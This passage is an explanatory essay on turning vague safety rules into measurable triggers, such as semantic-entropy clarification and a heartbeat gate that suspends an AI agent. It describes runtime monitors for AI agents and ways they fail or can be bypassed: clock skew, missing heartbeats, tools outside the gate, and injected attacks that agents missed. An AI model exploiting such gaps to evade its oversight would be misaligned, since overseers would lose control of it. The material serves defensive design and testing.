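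The engineers tested the templates on part of the European rules for certifying aircraft engines. They turned 36 requirements into 47, mostly by splitting compound ones, and the average length fell from 36.9 words to 25.6. They counted eight kinds of problem before and after the rewrite. Five disappeared: complexity, omission, duplication, untestability, and specifying how to build a system instead of what it should do. Ambiguity, vagueness and wordiness became less common but remained.

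This is encouraging but weak evidence. The engineers developed the templates while rewriting the same 36 requirements, so they never tried the finished set on new text. They acknowledged that the sample was small, that what counts as vague is a matter of opinion, and that they could not show they had found every omission.

The templates also can't fix an undefined term. One of the rewritten requirements is "The Engine Control System shall not cause unacceptable thrust or power oscillations." This is clearer than the original, but an engineer still can't tell from it which oscillations are unacceptable. "If breath failure occurs, then the system shall pause" fits the template for unwanted behaviour but doesn't define "breath failure". A program that searched for the standard's list of words would probably pass this requirement. An author can follow all this advice on wording without making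 the first five decisions.

### Rewriting "symbolic ambiguity"

The easiest reading of "symbolic ambiguity" to work with is an instruction that has more than one meaning. Suppose a user tells an AI calendar assistant on Monday 5 October, "Clear my calendar for the trip next Friday." The harm is that the assistant deletes the wrong meetings. The construct is that the instruction has several plausible meanings, and the observable is how much a language model's interpretations of it vary.

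The program sends the instruction to a named version of a model ten times, each time asking it to restate in one sentence what the user wants. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Delete everything on the 16th" and "remove all events on Friday of next week" would go into one group. Suppose the result is:

- 5 answers: delete the events on Friday 16 October
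- 3 answers: delete the events on Friday 9 October
- 2 answers: delete the events on every day of the trip

The entropy of these groups is a measure of how spread out they are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the answers in each group, and we add up one term for each group. Here the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so

H = 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 ≈ 1.49 bits.

If the user had typed "Clear my calendar for Friday 16 October", nine answers might say to delete that day's events and one might say to hide them from view. Then

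H = 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits.

H is 0 when all ten answers agree, 1 when they split evenly between two meanings, and about 3.32 when all ten differ.

When H exceeds a chosen threshold, the assistant should ask the user what they meant. The threshold should be below 1 bit, because a five–five split, the plainest kind of ambiguity, scores exactly 1 and wouldn't exceed a threshold of 1. Suppose the author chooses 0.8. A seven–three split (0.88) then meets the trigger, and an eight–two split (0.72) doesn't. An eight–one–one split (0.92) also meets it, although eight answers still agree, because dividing the other two answers into separate groups raises the entropy. An author who wants to treat the last two cases alike could instead require a question whenever the largest group has fewer than eight answers, which doesn't require calculating entropy.

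The complete rule might be:

"When a user gives an instruction that would delete or change a calendar event, the assistant shall obtain ten interpretations from the named model, group them by meaning and calculate H. If H exceeds 0.8 bits, or if fewer than ten interpretations arrive within 20 seconds, then the assistant shall ask the user which meaning they intended before it changes any event. The assistant shall store the instruction, the interpretations, the groups, H, the question and the user's answer."

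For each instruction, the program determines whether to ask, and it counts missing interpretations as a reason to do so. Another person with the same model and the stored interpretations could repeat the grouping and the arithmetic.

The definition keeps very little of the original phrase. It drops "symbolic", so an emoji with a private meaning will prompt a question only if the model happens to interpret it in several ways. It also changes "halt" to "ask", applies only to calendars, and uses a model's interpretations instead of a person's. Another author could reasonably have made different choices. Because the definition replaces the phrase rather than establishing what it meant, passing every test of this rule is no evidence that the original protocol worked.

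### The published method and where it fails

The calculation follows a method called semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) introduced its best-known form to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model that is making up an answer will often give a different one if asked again. The method groups answers by meaning because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer.

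*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a small model answered D to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. Its output probabilities suggested complete certainty. When the researchers sampled five answers, they got D, A, B, D and C, which form four groups with an entropy of 1.922 bits.

Farquhar and colleagues sampled answers to questions, whereas the calendar rule samples interpretations of an instruction. Two other methods are more similar to the rule. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) describes INTENT-SIM, which calculates entropy over simulated user intentions to decide when a clarifying question would help. *CLAIM* (2026) compares the entropy of a model's answers with a threshold, much as the calendar rule does with the entropy of interpretations.

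Semantic entropy fails badly when a model repeats the same mistake. If all ten answers agree, H is zero whether they are right or wrong. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using seven sets of questions and four language models. The share of wrongly answered questions for which all the sampled answers fell into one group ranged from 39%, on a set of ambiguous questions, to 99%, on summaries of financial texts. For GPT-5.4, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across the seven sets, where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

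An earlier test supports the same conclusion. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and got 0.58 on the same measure. The paper concludes that the method detects uncertainty rather than error. This fairly describes what Farquhar and colleagues set out to do, since a misconception that a model repeats every time is not arbitrary.

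These figures cover wrong answers, so they don't measure how often the calendar rule would fail, but the rule has the same weakness. If the model always takes "next Friday" to mean the 16th, H will be zero, and the assistant will delete the wrong day's meetings for every user who meant the 9th. Collecting more interpretations from the same model wouldn't help. The stored records might help if they also included complaints from users the assistant hadn't asked.

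An instruction can also be incomplete without being ambiguous. Ten interpretations of "Book a table for my birthday" might all agree, and the number of guests would still be missing. *CLAIM* uses a language model to judge separately whether anything essential is missing, and another model to settle any disagreement between that judgment and the entropy score. This catches more cases, but it gives an inspector two more models to check.

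The grouping matters as much as the threshold. If the program failed to distinguish the two Fridays, the groups of 5 and 3 would merge into one of 8, and H would fall from 1.49 to 0.72, below the trigger. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity and had to vary the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.95 for different sets of questions. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) warns that poor thresholds or grouping can create false assurance. A definition therefore has to specify the grouping procedure as exactly as the formula. It also has to state the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its output varies, because at a temperature of zero the ten interpretations would be nearly identical and the trigger would almost never be met.

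Ten is also a small sample. Suppose that, in the long run, the model would choose one meaning 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. The second meaning has about a 32% chance of appearing at least three times in ten, so the assistant would ask about the same instruction about one time in three and act without asking the rest of the time. A meaning with a 10% share would be missing from the sample about 35% of the time.

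An author could avoid the arithmetic by asking a model directly whether an instruction is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) includes a prompt for this that describes an ambiguous question as one that can have several interpretations or "lacks sufficient context". "Sufficient" is on the standard's list of words to avoid, and here it leaves the model to decide how much context is enough. The paper also reports that models often recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, so a system can detect the trigger correctly and still omit the response.

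### Rewriting "breath failure"

In medicine, "breath failure" could mean respiratory failure or apnoea, and clinicians have a definition for each. Respiratory failure means that too little oxygen gets into the blood or too little carbon dioxide gets out. The conventional criteria are an oxygen pressure in arterial blood below 8.0 kilopascals (60 mmHg), a carbon dioxide pressure above 6.0 kilopascals (45 mmHg), or both. Doctors call it type 1 if only the oxygen is abnormal, and type 2 if the carbon dioxide is too high.

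The instrument is a blood-gas analyser, and the unit is one sample from one patient. The oxygen criterion assumes the patient is breathing ordinary air at sea level, because extra oxygen can raise the reading without curing the failure. For example, a patient on an oxygen mask might have a reassuring oxygen pressure of 11 kilopascals but a carbon dioxide pressure of 9. The thresholds are also partly conventional, and some textbooks set the carbon dioxide threshold at 50 mmHg.

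Apnoea is a pause in breathing. For adults, the scoring manual of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine requires the airflow signal to fall by at least 90% from its level before the event and stay that low for at least 10 seconds. In a diagnostic sleep study, the signal usually comes from a sensor at the nose and mouth that detects the warmth of exhaled air. A 95% fall counts as an apnoea if it lasts 12 seconds but not if it lasts 9. An 80% fall lasting 30 seconds is too small to count, though it may be a hypopnoea, a shallower event with its own rule.

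These definitions apply to different people. Someone can stop breathing for 12 seconds in their sleep and have normal blood gases the next morning. Someone with severe pneumonia can be in respiratory failure while breathing 30 times a minute, with no apnoea. An author who writes "breath failure" has to choose between the definitions based on what the response is for.

Suppose the thing that has to pause is a pump giving a patient an opioid painkiller, a type of drug that can slow or stop breathing. The pump needs an answer within seconds. A blood-gas result takes minutes and requires somebody to draw the blood, so an apnoea rule is the more practical choice:

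"While the pump is delivering an opioid, if the airflow signal falls by 90% or more from its average over the previous two minutes and stays that low for 10 seconds, then the pump shall stop the infusion within 2 seconds and sound an alarm. The pump shall store the airflow signal and the time of each stop. Only a nurse may restart the infusion."

The two-minute average and the 2-second deadline are invented, and a hospital would need evidence for both. The rule implicitly covers one kind of missing data. If the sensor slips off the patient's face, the signal goes flat and the pump stops as though breathing had ceased. Stopping is probably the right response, but the alarm would send a nurse to check for a breathing problem when the fault is in the sensor. The rule doesn't cover a sensor that sends no signal at all, so its author still has to specify what the pump should do then.

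Borrowing a respected definition doesn't make the rule valid for this purpose. The sleep academy wrote its criteria for people scoring recordings, and adults can have a few apnoeas an hour without having a sleep disorder. At two apnoeas an hour, the pump would stop 16 times in an eight-hour night, possibly leaving the patient in pain. The rule could also miss real danger, because opioids often make breathing slow and shallow before they stop it. A patient whose airflow had fallen by 70% could get steadily worse for several minutes without meeting the trigger.

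The rewriting also dropped every other reading of "breath", including the engineer's periodic signal from a running program.

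## Turning the definition into a check that a machine can run

The easiest reading of "breath failure" to automate is the engineer's, a missed signal from a running program. Suppose an AI agent, a language model that acts by calling tools such as an email program or a database, works under a supervisor, a second program that can stop it. All the agent's tool calls pass through a small third program, the gate. The harm is that the agent goes on acting after the supervisor has failed. The rule is:

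"The supervisor shall send the gate a message every second. If no message arrives for 3 seconds, the gate shall suspend the agent's actions within 2 seconds."

To suspend the agent's actions here means to stop passing its tool calls on.

### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

Engineers call a regular message like this a heartbeat. Its content hardly matters, because the receiver only has to notice when it stops. Engineers usually detect this with a watchdog timer, a countdown that a working program keeps restarting. If the program freezes, the countdown runs out, and the timer typically puts the machine into a safe state and reboots it. Many small control computers have a watchdog built in.

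Spacecraft carry a slower version, a timer that restarts with every command from Earth. If it runs out, the craft treats its receiver as faulty and tries to restore contact, in some cases by switching to backup hardware. Without the timer, a failed receiver could end the mission, because nobody can go out to repair it. Windows tries to reset a graphics card that doesn't finish a task or give way to another within a time limit, which is 2 seconds by default.

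The 3-second countdown in our rule barely allows for two lost messages in a row. If messages leave at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds and the network loses the middle two, the last one has to arrive within 3 seconds of the first. If it takes even 20 milliseconds longer to travel than the first did, the trigger is met. An author who wants to tolerate two lost messages should choose a longer countdown, such as 3.5 seconds.

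### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how things change over time. It starts from conditions that are true or false at any given moment, and our rule needs two of them:

- lost: at least 3 seconds have passed since the last message arrived
- suspended: the gate is passing no tool calls on

It also needs two operators. "Always", written G (for "globally"), means that something holds at every moment. "Eventually within 2 seconds", written F≤2, means that something holds now or at some moment in the next 2 seconds. With an arrow for "if … then", the rule becomes

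G(lost → F≤2 suspended).

This formula settles two questions that the English sentence left open, arguably both badly. If the messages resume after a 4-second silence, "lost" was true for a second, so the formula still requires a suspension even though the supervisor is back. If the supervisor never returns, the formula requires only that the next suspended moment is never more than 2 seconds away. A gate could comply by suspending the agent for a tenth of a second in every 2 seconds, which would let the agent act 95% of the time.

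If we write "silence" for the number of seconds since the last message, an alternative is

G(silence ≥ 5 → suspended).

This version lets the agent carry on if the supervisor returns after 4 seconds, and otherwise keeps it suspended for as long as the silence lasts. It is probably what most people would want, though the first formula is closer to the wording. The two agree on both of these logs:

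| Time (s) | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | message arrives | message arrives |
| 1.0 | message arrives | message arrives |
| 2.0 | message arrives | message arrives |
| 5.8 | agent sends an email | agent sends an email |
| 6.4 | gate suspends the agent | |
| 7.3 | | gate suspends the agent |
| 8.0 | log ends | log ends |

Until 5.0 seconds, "lost" is false and the first formula requires nothing. At 5.0 "lost" becomes true, so "suspended" has to be true at some moment between 5.0 and 7.0. In Log A it is true from 6.4 onwards. We also have to check the later moments, since "lost" stays true. At 6.0, for example, the window runs to 8.0, which includes 6.4. From 6.4 onwards the agent is already suspended, so Log A satisfies the rule.

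In Log B, the gate does nothing between 5.0 and 7.0, so the rule fails by 0.3 seconds. A monitor could report the failure just after 7.0, whether or not the gate acts later.

The email at 5.8 does not break the rule in either log, because the rule allows the agent to act for up to 5 seconds after the last message. An agent can send many emails in that time, and whether that is tolerable has to be decided during validation.

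### Which rules a monitor can decide

Log A satisfies the rule only because the log has ended. If the system were still running at 8.0 seconds, it could break the rule a minute later. Runtime verification, the study of how to check a system while it runs, therefore uses three verdicts, which Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls "true", "false" and "?". The monitor reports "true" if every continuation of the log would satisfy the rule, "false" if every continuation would violate it, and "?" (not yet known) otherwise. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) restates the formal definition from earlier work by some of the same researchers.

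The available verdicts depend on the form of the rule:

| Rule | Can a finite log confirm it? | Can a finite log refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never X | No | Yes, as soon as X happens |
| Eventually Y | Yes, as soon as Y happens | No |
| Every X is eventually followed by Y | No | No |
| Every X is followed by Y within 2 seconds | No | Yes, 2 seconds after an unanswered X |

The table is for a monitor that has only the log. A monitor that also has a model of the system can sometimes conclude more, though nobody has such a model of an AI agent. In one of Bollig's examples, a system either raises an error once or sends a different signal once, never both. When the monitor detects the other signal, it can report that no error will ever occur.

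A rule in the third row is useless for monitoring a system that never stops, because ordinary monitors always return "inconclusive" for it (Fischer, 2025, *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*). If our rule said that the gate must suspend the agent "eventually", a gate that had done nothing for a week would not yet have broken it. Our rule sets a 2-second deadline, which puts it in the last row.

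When a session has a definite end, that end can serve as the deadline. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the example of a customer-service agent that must send a confirmation after each refund. The requirement stays pending until the agent sends the confirmation, and if the session closes first, the monitor reports a failure. Reporting at the end of the session is soon enough for a missed confirmation, but too late when an agent has lost its supervisor.

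Some clear rules need a richer notation than basic temporal logic. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, this logic can express "a drift alarm fires within k steps" but can't directly express a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window, because it has no arithmetic for adding them up.

### A formula over "ambiguous(x)"

We can now write "halt on symbolic ambiguity" in the same form, with x for the user's latest instruction:

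G(ambiguous(x) → F≤2 halted).

This is less rigorous than the heartbeat rule, although it looks equally so. The gate computes "lost" by subtracting one time from another, but "ambiguous(x)" needs a classifier, such as the semantic entropy score for the calendar assistant. Suppose users give 1,000 instructions, of which 100 are ambiguous. The classifier flags 70 of those, and the system halts within 2 seconds every time. The monitor will report no violations even though the system acted on 30 ambiguous instructions, because the monitor checks only that the system halts when the classifier flags an instruction.

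*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a case of unreliable classification. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. In the sequence the paper reproduces, the car switched back and forth between classifying her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, so it never worked out where she was heading. A check that the car always brakes for a pedestrian in its path would have recorded no violation, because the car never classified her as a pedestrian.

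Much simpler classifiers make mistakes too. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used keywords to decide which tool calls counted as risky and which as approvals. One of the approval keywords, "ack", also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. They found and fixed the error. The keyword method exactly matched human labels for 47 of 54 tool names.

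### Enforcing written rules on AI agents

Several research groups have built gates of this kind. AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for writing the rules. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check when it happens, and the response. For example, before the agent transfers money, the program checks whether the recipient is a verified family member, and if not, asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop, take a predefined action, or have the language model re-examine its plan.

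Wang and colleagues tested rules for a simulated household robot on ten kinds of hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the kind, and with them it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. For agents that write and run code, the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe programs, and each check took about 3 milliseconds. The researchers had written these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the results are weaker evidence of how well such rules handle unforeseen dangers. The rules also flagged 24 programs in a category called "unsafe deserialization", all of which the researchers judged harmless.

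They also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules from plain-English requirements. It turned "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The researchers blamed the vague requirement and recommended more precise ones.

Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, uses temporal logic directly. It compiles each rule into a small state machine and checks every proposed tool call before it runs. If a call would break a rule, ContrAgent blocks it, redirects it or refers it to a person. For example, if a rule requires approval before a refund and caps refunds at $42, ContrAgent would block a $50 refund even after approval.

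The researchers compared ways of making a Gemini model follow the written procedures of seven customer-service organisations:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedures given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The figures are impressive, but two of the three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software was the basis for ContrAgent, and nobody else appears to have repeated the tests. The rules also suited the method, because the procedures were mostly explicit conditions and numerical limits.

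In other cases, ContrAgent couldn't express some of the rules. For another set of customer-service policies, it covered the 37 rules it could decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out those that depended on facts in the company's database. In a test of attacks hidden in emails and web pages, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no harmful tool call. Some got the agent to write something harmful in its reply. ContrAgent's temporal operators also count the agent's actions rather than seconds, so "within two" would mean within two actions, and our heartbeat rule would need a separate clock.

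Some systems can also look up facts. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Agent-C, which can check that an order belongs to the customer who has just logged in. They say AgentSpec's rules can't express this check. In their tests on retail and airline tasks, agents built on freely downloadable models followed the policies 38% of the time with no safeguard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. But a program that blocks every call that breaks its rules ought to score 100% on those rules, so the score is good evidence of verification but little evidence that the rules were the right ones.

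Even a well-written rule is useless if the log doesn't record the facts it refers to. Kekatos and colleagues checked recorded runs of AI agents from public test sets against five rules of the form "no risky action without earlier approval". On one set, AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70% of the successful attacks but also 29% of the harmless runs, mainly because AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals. The user gives one instruction at the start and sends nothing more, so every deletion or payment counts as unapproved. In another set, where the agent has to ask before it changes anything, 52.5% of the runs contained permission before the change.

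None of the attack sets recorded the time of each action, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with deadlines. Under a rule that consent lasts 24 hours, their monitor correctly passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48. They propose that every log entry include twelve fields, including the time, an approval number and the state of the system before and after the action.

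### Faults that a precise rule can still have

The heartbeat rule has a measurable trigger, a deadline and a log, but a system that implements it can still fail in at least four ways.

The check can also fail because the two programs' clocks differ. Suppose the supervisor stamps each message with the time it was sent, and the gate subtracts that from its own time. If the gate's clock is 4 seconds fast, every message looks 4 seconds old on arrival, and the agent never gets to work. If it is 4 seconds slow, the gate won't detect a silence until 7 seconds after the last message. The gate should instead time each arrival on its own clock, preferably with a counter that only runs forward, because computers sometimes set their ordinary clocks back. An inspector who compares the two programs' logs has the same problem. Log B shows the gate acting 0.3 seconds late, but that figure is unreliable if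 the log combines times from two clocks that differ by half a second.

Missing data can also look like safety. A heartbeat largely prevents this, because the gate stops the agent when messages stop arriving. If the supervisor sent a message only to stop the agent, a cut cable would look the same as a day without trouble. But a heartbeat check can still fail if no message has ever arrived. Suppose the gate checks whether the last message arrived more than 3 seconds ago. With no arrival time to compare, many programs would treat the answer as "no", and an agent started without a supervisor could run indefinitely. To prevent this, the gate should start the countdown as soon as it starts running.

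If the monitor's log stops recording for a minute, it will show no violations for that minute, but the monitor should report a gap instead of a pass. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) has monitors that see only part of a system return a separate verdict, "undefined", when a rule is neither satisfied nor violated.

A monitor can also fail along with the system it watches. If the gate's timer runs inside the agent's own program, one crash can stop the timer while a tool call is still under way. Engineers often put a watchdog on a separate chip for this reason. A subtler fault is possible if one part of the supervisor sends the heartbeats and another checks the agent's actions, because the heartbeats can continue after the checks have frozen. The supervisor should therefore send each heartbeat only after completing a round of checks.

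Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the same fault in self-driving cars. A safety program may check each planned manoeuvre against the car's picture of the road, but if the car's cameras and software have missed a pedestrian, the safety program will miss her too. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no feasible test can establish this, partly because some situations are hard for every system. They have more confidence in simple guards that don't rely on AI, such as an ordinary navigation system that keeps a drone inside a permitted area.

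Finally, the response may never have run. If the supervisor has worked all year, nobody has seen the gate suspend anything. A recent update may have given the agent a new tool whose calls bypass the gate, or the gate may hold back new calls while a deletion that began earlier runs for another 40 seconds. ContrAgent has a related limit, because withholding a tool's result from the agent doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

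### Testing by deliberate fault injection

The way to find such faults before an emergency does is to cause the emergency on purpose. In fault injection, testers break one part of a system deliberately and compare what happens with a result they wrote down beforehand. For the heartbeat rule, they might start with these tests:

| Injected fault | Expected result | Design error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
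| Kill the supervisor | Suspension 3 to 5 seconds after the last message | The response doesn't work |
| Drop one message | No suspension | The trigger is too sensitive |
| Start the agent with no supervisor | Suspension within 5 seconds | Missing data passes for safety |
| Move the gate's clock by 4 seconds | No change in behaviour | The gate compares two clocks |
| Freeze the supervisor's judging part | Suspension, because the heartbeats stop | The heartbeats come from a separate part |
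| Crash the gate | No tool calls get through | The agent can bypass the gate |

The second and fourth tests check that the gate doesn't act when it shouldn't. Without them, a gate that suspended the agent permanently would pass. The testers should time the results with a third clock, since the gate's log may be wrong in the same way as the gate.

They can test the monitor more easily by feeding it Log B. If it doesn't report a violation at 7.0 seconds, the monitor is faulty, and its clean reports from the past year can't be relied on.

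Testers would normally begin with a copy of the system, where a mistake can't send real emails. But the copy may differ from the live system, for example by lacking the new tool that bypasses the gate, so at some point somebody has to kill the supervisor process on the live system, at a quiet hour and with a person standing by. The first such test would probably reveal a gap in the rule, which doesn't specify when an agent suspended by the gate may start again or who decides.

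## Testing whether different people apply the rule alike

A gate can check whether a heartbeat is late by subtracting one time from another, and it will get the same answer every time. Many other triggers need a rater to read a transcript and decide, for example, whether the user was in distress. If two raters apply the same rule to the same transcript and reach different answers, the response depends on which rater reads it.

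### Running the test

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to pause "if the user is very upset". To test whether different people apply this rule alike, the developer first collects cases where the user is clearly very upset, cases where the user clearly isn't, and plenty of borderline ones, because almost any wording will pass if every case is obvious.

Past disputes are a good source of borderline cases. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, produce many of them because large sums can depend on one word. *It's Not on the House*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, reports that traders moved about $57 million on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the Super Bowl. She appeared briefly in the background of the halftime show, without a microphone. Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Face a Growing Problem With Language Rules* (2026) describes a bet that a football announcer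 would say "turf", in which the announcer said that a player "turfs him".

An author can also invent borderline cases. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) gave a language model pairs of rival policies and asked for situations that comply with one and violate the other. The same method works well for triggers, as long as there are two candidate wordings to compare.

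Several raters then judge every case independently. They should not have helped write the rule, and they should apply its wording even if they dislike the result. In a study of this kind with human raters, Dong and colleagues told them to act like a referee applying the rules of a game. They also shuffled the cases, added attention checks that stated which answers to select, and replaced the 7% of raters who got one wrong. It also helps to show each rater a few cases twice, since a rater who answers the same case differently each time can't be expected to agree with anyone else.

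Next, the author measures the agreement, reads the cases that divided the raters, rewrites the rule, and repeats the test with new cases and new raters. New raters are needed because the old ones may remember the discussion, and new cases because the author will have fitted the new wording to the old ones. A language model can help review the disputed cases. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4 in 2023 to label content under a draft policy, explain where its labels differed from people's, and suggest clearer wording.

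### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two raters read 100 transcripts and decide whether each user was very upset:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 transcripts, so their raw agreement is 0.80. Each rater says yes 20% of the time. But if they answered at random at that rate, they would still both say yes on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the transcripts and both say no on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, for a total agreement of 0.68.

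Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far the raters got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 ÷ 0.32 = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. A kappa of 0.375 counts as "fair" on one widely used scale, but the scale's bands are arbitrary. The table is more informative because it shows that rater B would order only half of the 20 pauses that rater A would order.

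Raw agreement is most misleading when the trigger is rare, as most safety triggers are. Suppose each rater flags 5 of the 100 transcripts, but never the same ones. They still agree on the 90 that neither flagged, so a developer could truthfully advertise "90% agreement". Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05. A rater who answered no to every transcript without reading any would agree with a colleague who flagged 5 on the other 95, but kappa would be 0.

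Kappa depends partly on the mix of cases in the test. If the raters had both said yes to 40 transcripts and both said no to 40, with the same 20 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 0.80 but kappa would be 0.60. An author can therefore raise kappa by adding more clear positives to the test, without changing the rule. Kappa is also imprecise in small tests. For the table above, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.62. The author should publish the table along with kappa and explain how they chose the cases.

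### The DELTA score

Kappa gives one number for a whole set of cases and doesn't account for raters who can't decide. Dong and colleagues' measure, DELTA, scores each case separately and counts indecision as a form of disagreement.

Each rater answers two questions about a policy and a case: does the policy permit this, and does it prohibit this? The answers should logically be opposites, but a rater may give the same answer to both. For example, if a school's policy is that students cannot use AI for homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself, a rater might say that the policy neither permits nor prohibits this. A rater who answers "permitted" and "not prohibited" gets a score of 1, "not permitted" and "prohibited" gets 0, and the same answer to both questions gets 0.5.

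If x is the average of these scores for a case, the disagreement on that case is

d = 4x(1 − x).

The formula comes from the chance that two verdicts drawn independently from the pool conflict, which is 2x(1 − x). That chance is at most one half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 (everybody agrees) to 1 (an even split). The policy's DELTA score is the average of d over all cases.

Dong and colleagues built DELTA for texts that permit or prohibit things, so adapting it to triggers requires separate validation. For a trigger, the two questions could be whether the rule requires the response in this case and whether it allows the system to continue without responding.

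Take the calendar assistant again. Ten raters apply the wording "ask the user if the instruction contains symbolic ambiguity". Ten others apply a new wording, "ask the user if the instruction fits two or more different sets of events in the calendar". All twenty see the same calendar and the same four instructions, and for simplicity nobody is undecided. These are the numbers who say that the assistant must ask:

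| Instruction | Old wording | d | New wording | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear my calendar for the trip next Friday" | 5 | 1.00 | 10 | 0.00 |
| "Move lunch with Sam to Thursday" (there are two such lunches) | 6 | 0.96 | 9 | 0.36 |
| "Cancel my" and a tooth emoji (there is one dental appointment) | 3 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.00 |
| "Delete everything on Friday 16 October" and an upside-down face | 8 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.36 |
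| **DELTA** | | **0.86** | | **0.18** |

The score falls from 0.86 to 0.18, but the majority answer to the last instruction has reversed. Under the old wording, eight of the ten raters wanted the assistant to ask, perhaps because the upside-down face suggested a joke. Under the new wording, nine of the ten would let it delete the whole day without asking. The author has to decide whether that answer is acceptable, because DELTA measures only whether raters agree. A rule that the assistant must ask only if the instruction contains the word "purple" would score 0, since every rater would apply it the same way.

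The disagreement on a case splits exactly into indecision within raters and difference between them:

d = 4 × (average of r(1 − r)) + 4 × (variance of r),

where r is one rater's score. Only undecided raters add to the first term, because r(1 − r) is zero when r is 0 or 1. If four raters say yes, four say no and two are undecided, the terms are 0.2 and 0.8. If all ten are undecided, they are 1 and 0. Both cases have the maximum d of 1, but they probably need different repairs. Ten undecided raters suggest that the rule gives them nothing to go on, while two confident camps suggest that it has two readings.

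DELTA scores are comparable only when the cases and the pool of raters are the same. Following the advice to use new cases and new raters in every round therefore makes it hard to compare rounds, because a lower score might only mean that the new cases were easier. The calendar example avoids this problem by giving the old wording to half of the new raters.

The test doesn't need a huge number of cases or raters. Using simulated raters, Dong and colleagues found that ranking twenty policies with 10 cases and 10 raters gave nearly the same order as the full set of 20 cases and 30 raters. The average rank correlation was 0.87, where 1 means the orderings match and about 0 means they are unrelated. The smaller sets came from the same pool as the full one, so a new set of cases might produce a different order.

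### How well DELTA holds up

Recruiting people for every draft is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built a version in which language models write the cases and act as the raters. Each simulated rater is given an identity, such as a student activist, and writes a paragraph about its values before judging any cases.

They wrote 20 university speech policies and compared how this version and people applied them to 20 real campus controversies. Thirty Americans, split evenly among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged each policy. Some policies were precise, such as a ban on true threats of violence. Others gave the raters almost nothing to apply. For example, raters had to decide whether "The university affirms its commitment to truth" allowed an instructor to post a comment regretting that a gunman had missed Donald Trump.

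The simulated scores had a moderate rank correlation with the human ones (0.48). Directly asking a language model how ambiguous each policy was did much worse, as did measuring how concrete the words were. The simulated raters might therefore help an author find the worst of several drafts, but they wouldn't settle which of two similar drafts is clearer. The comparison covers only one subject in one country.

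In an adversarial test, the researchers ran DELTA, their method for ranking policies by ambiguity, on 20 policies modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Ten sounded vague but were meant to produce agreement, and ten sounded concrete but relied on a contested term. DELTA ranked the ten vague-sounding policies as the least ambiguous, while a language model asked to rate the policies directly put them in nearly the reverse order. This is good evidence that a rule can sound precise and still divide people. It is weaker evidence for DELTA, because the researchers designed the simulated raters to disagree about the contested term, and they acknowledge that someone could build a similar test to defeat DELTA.

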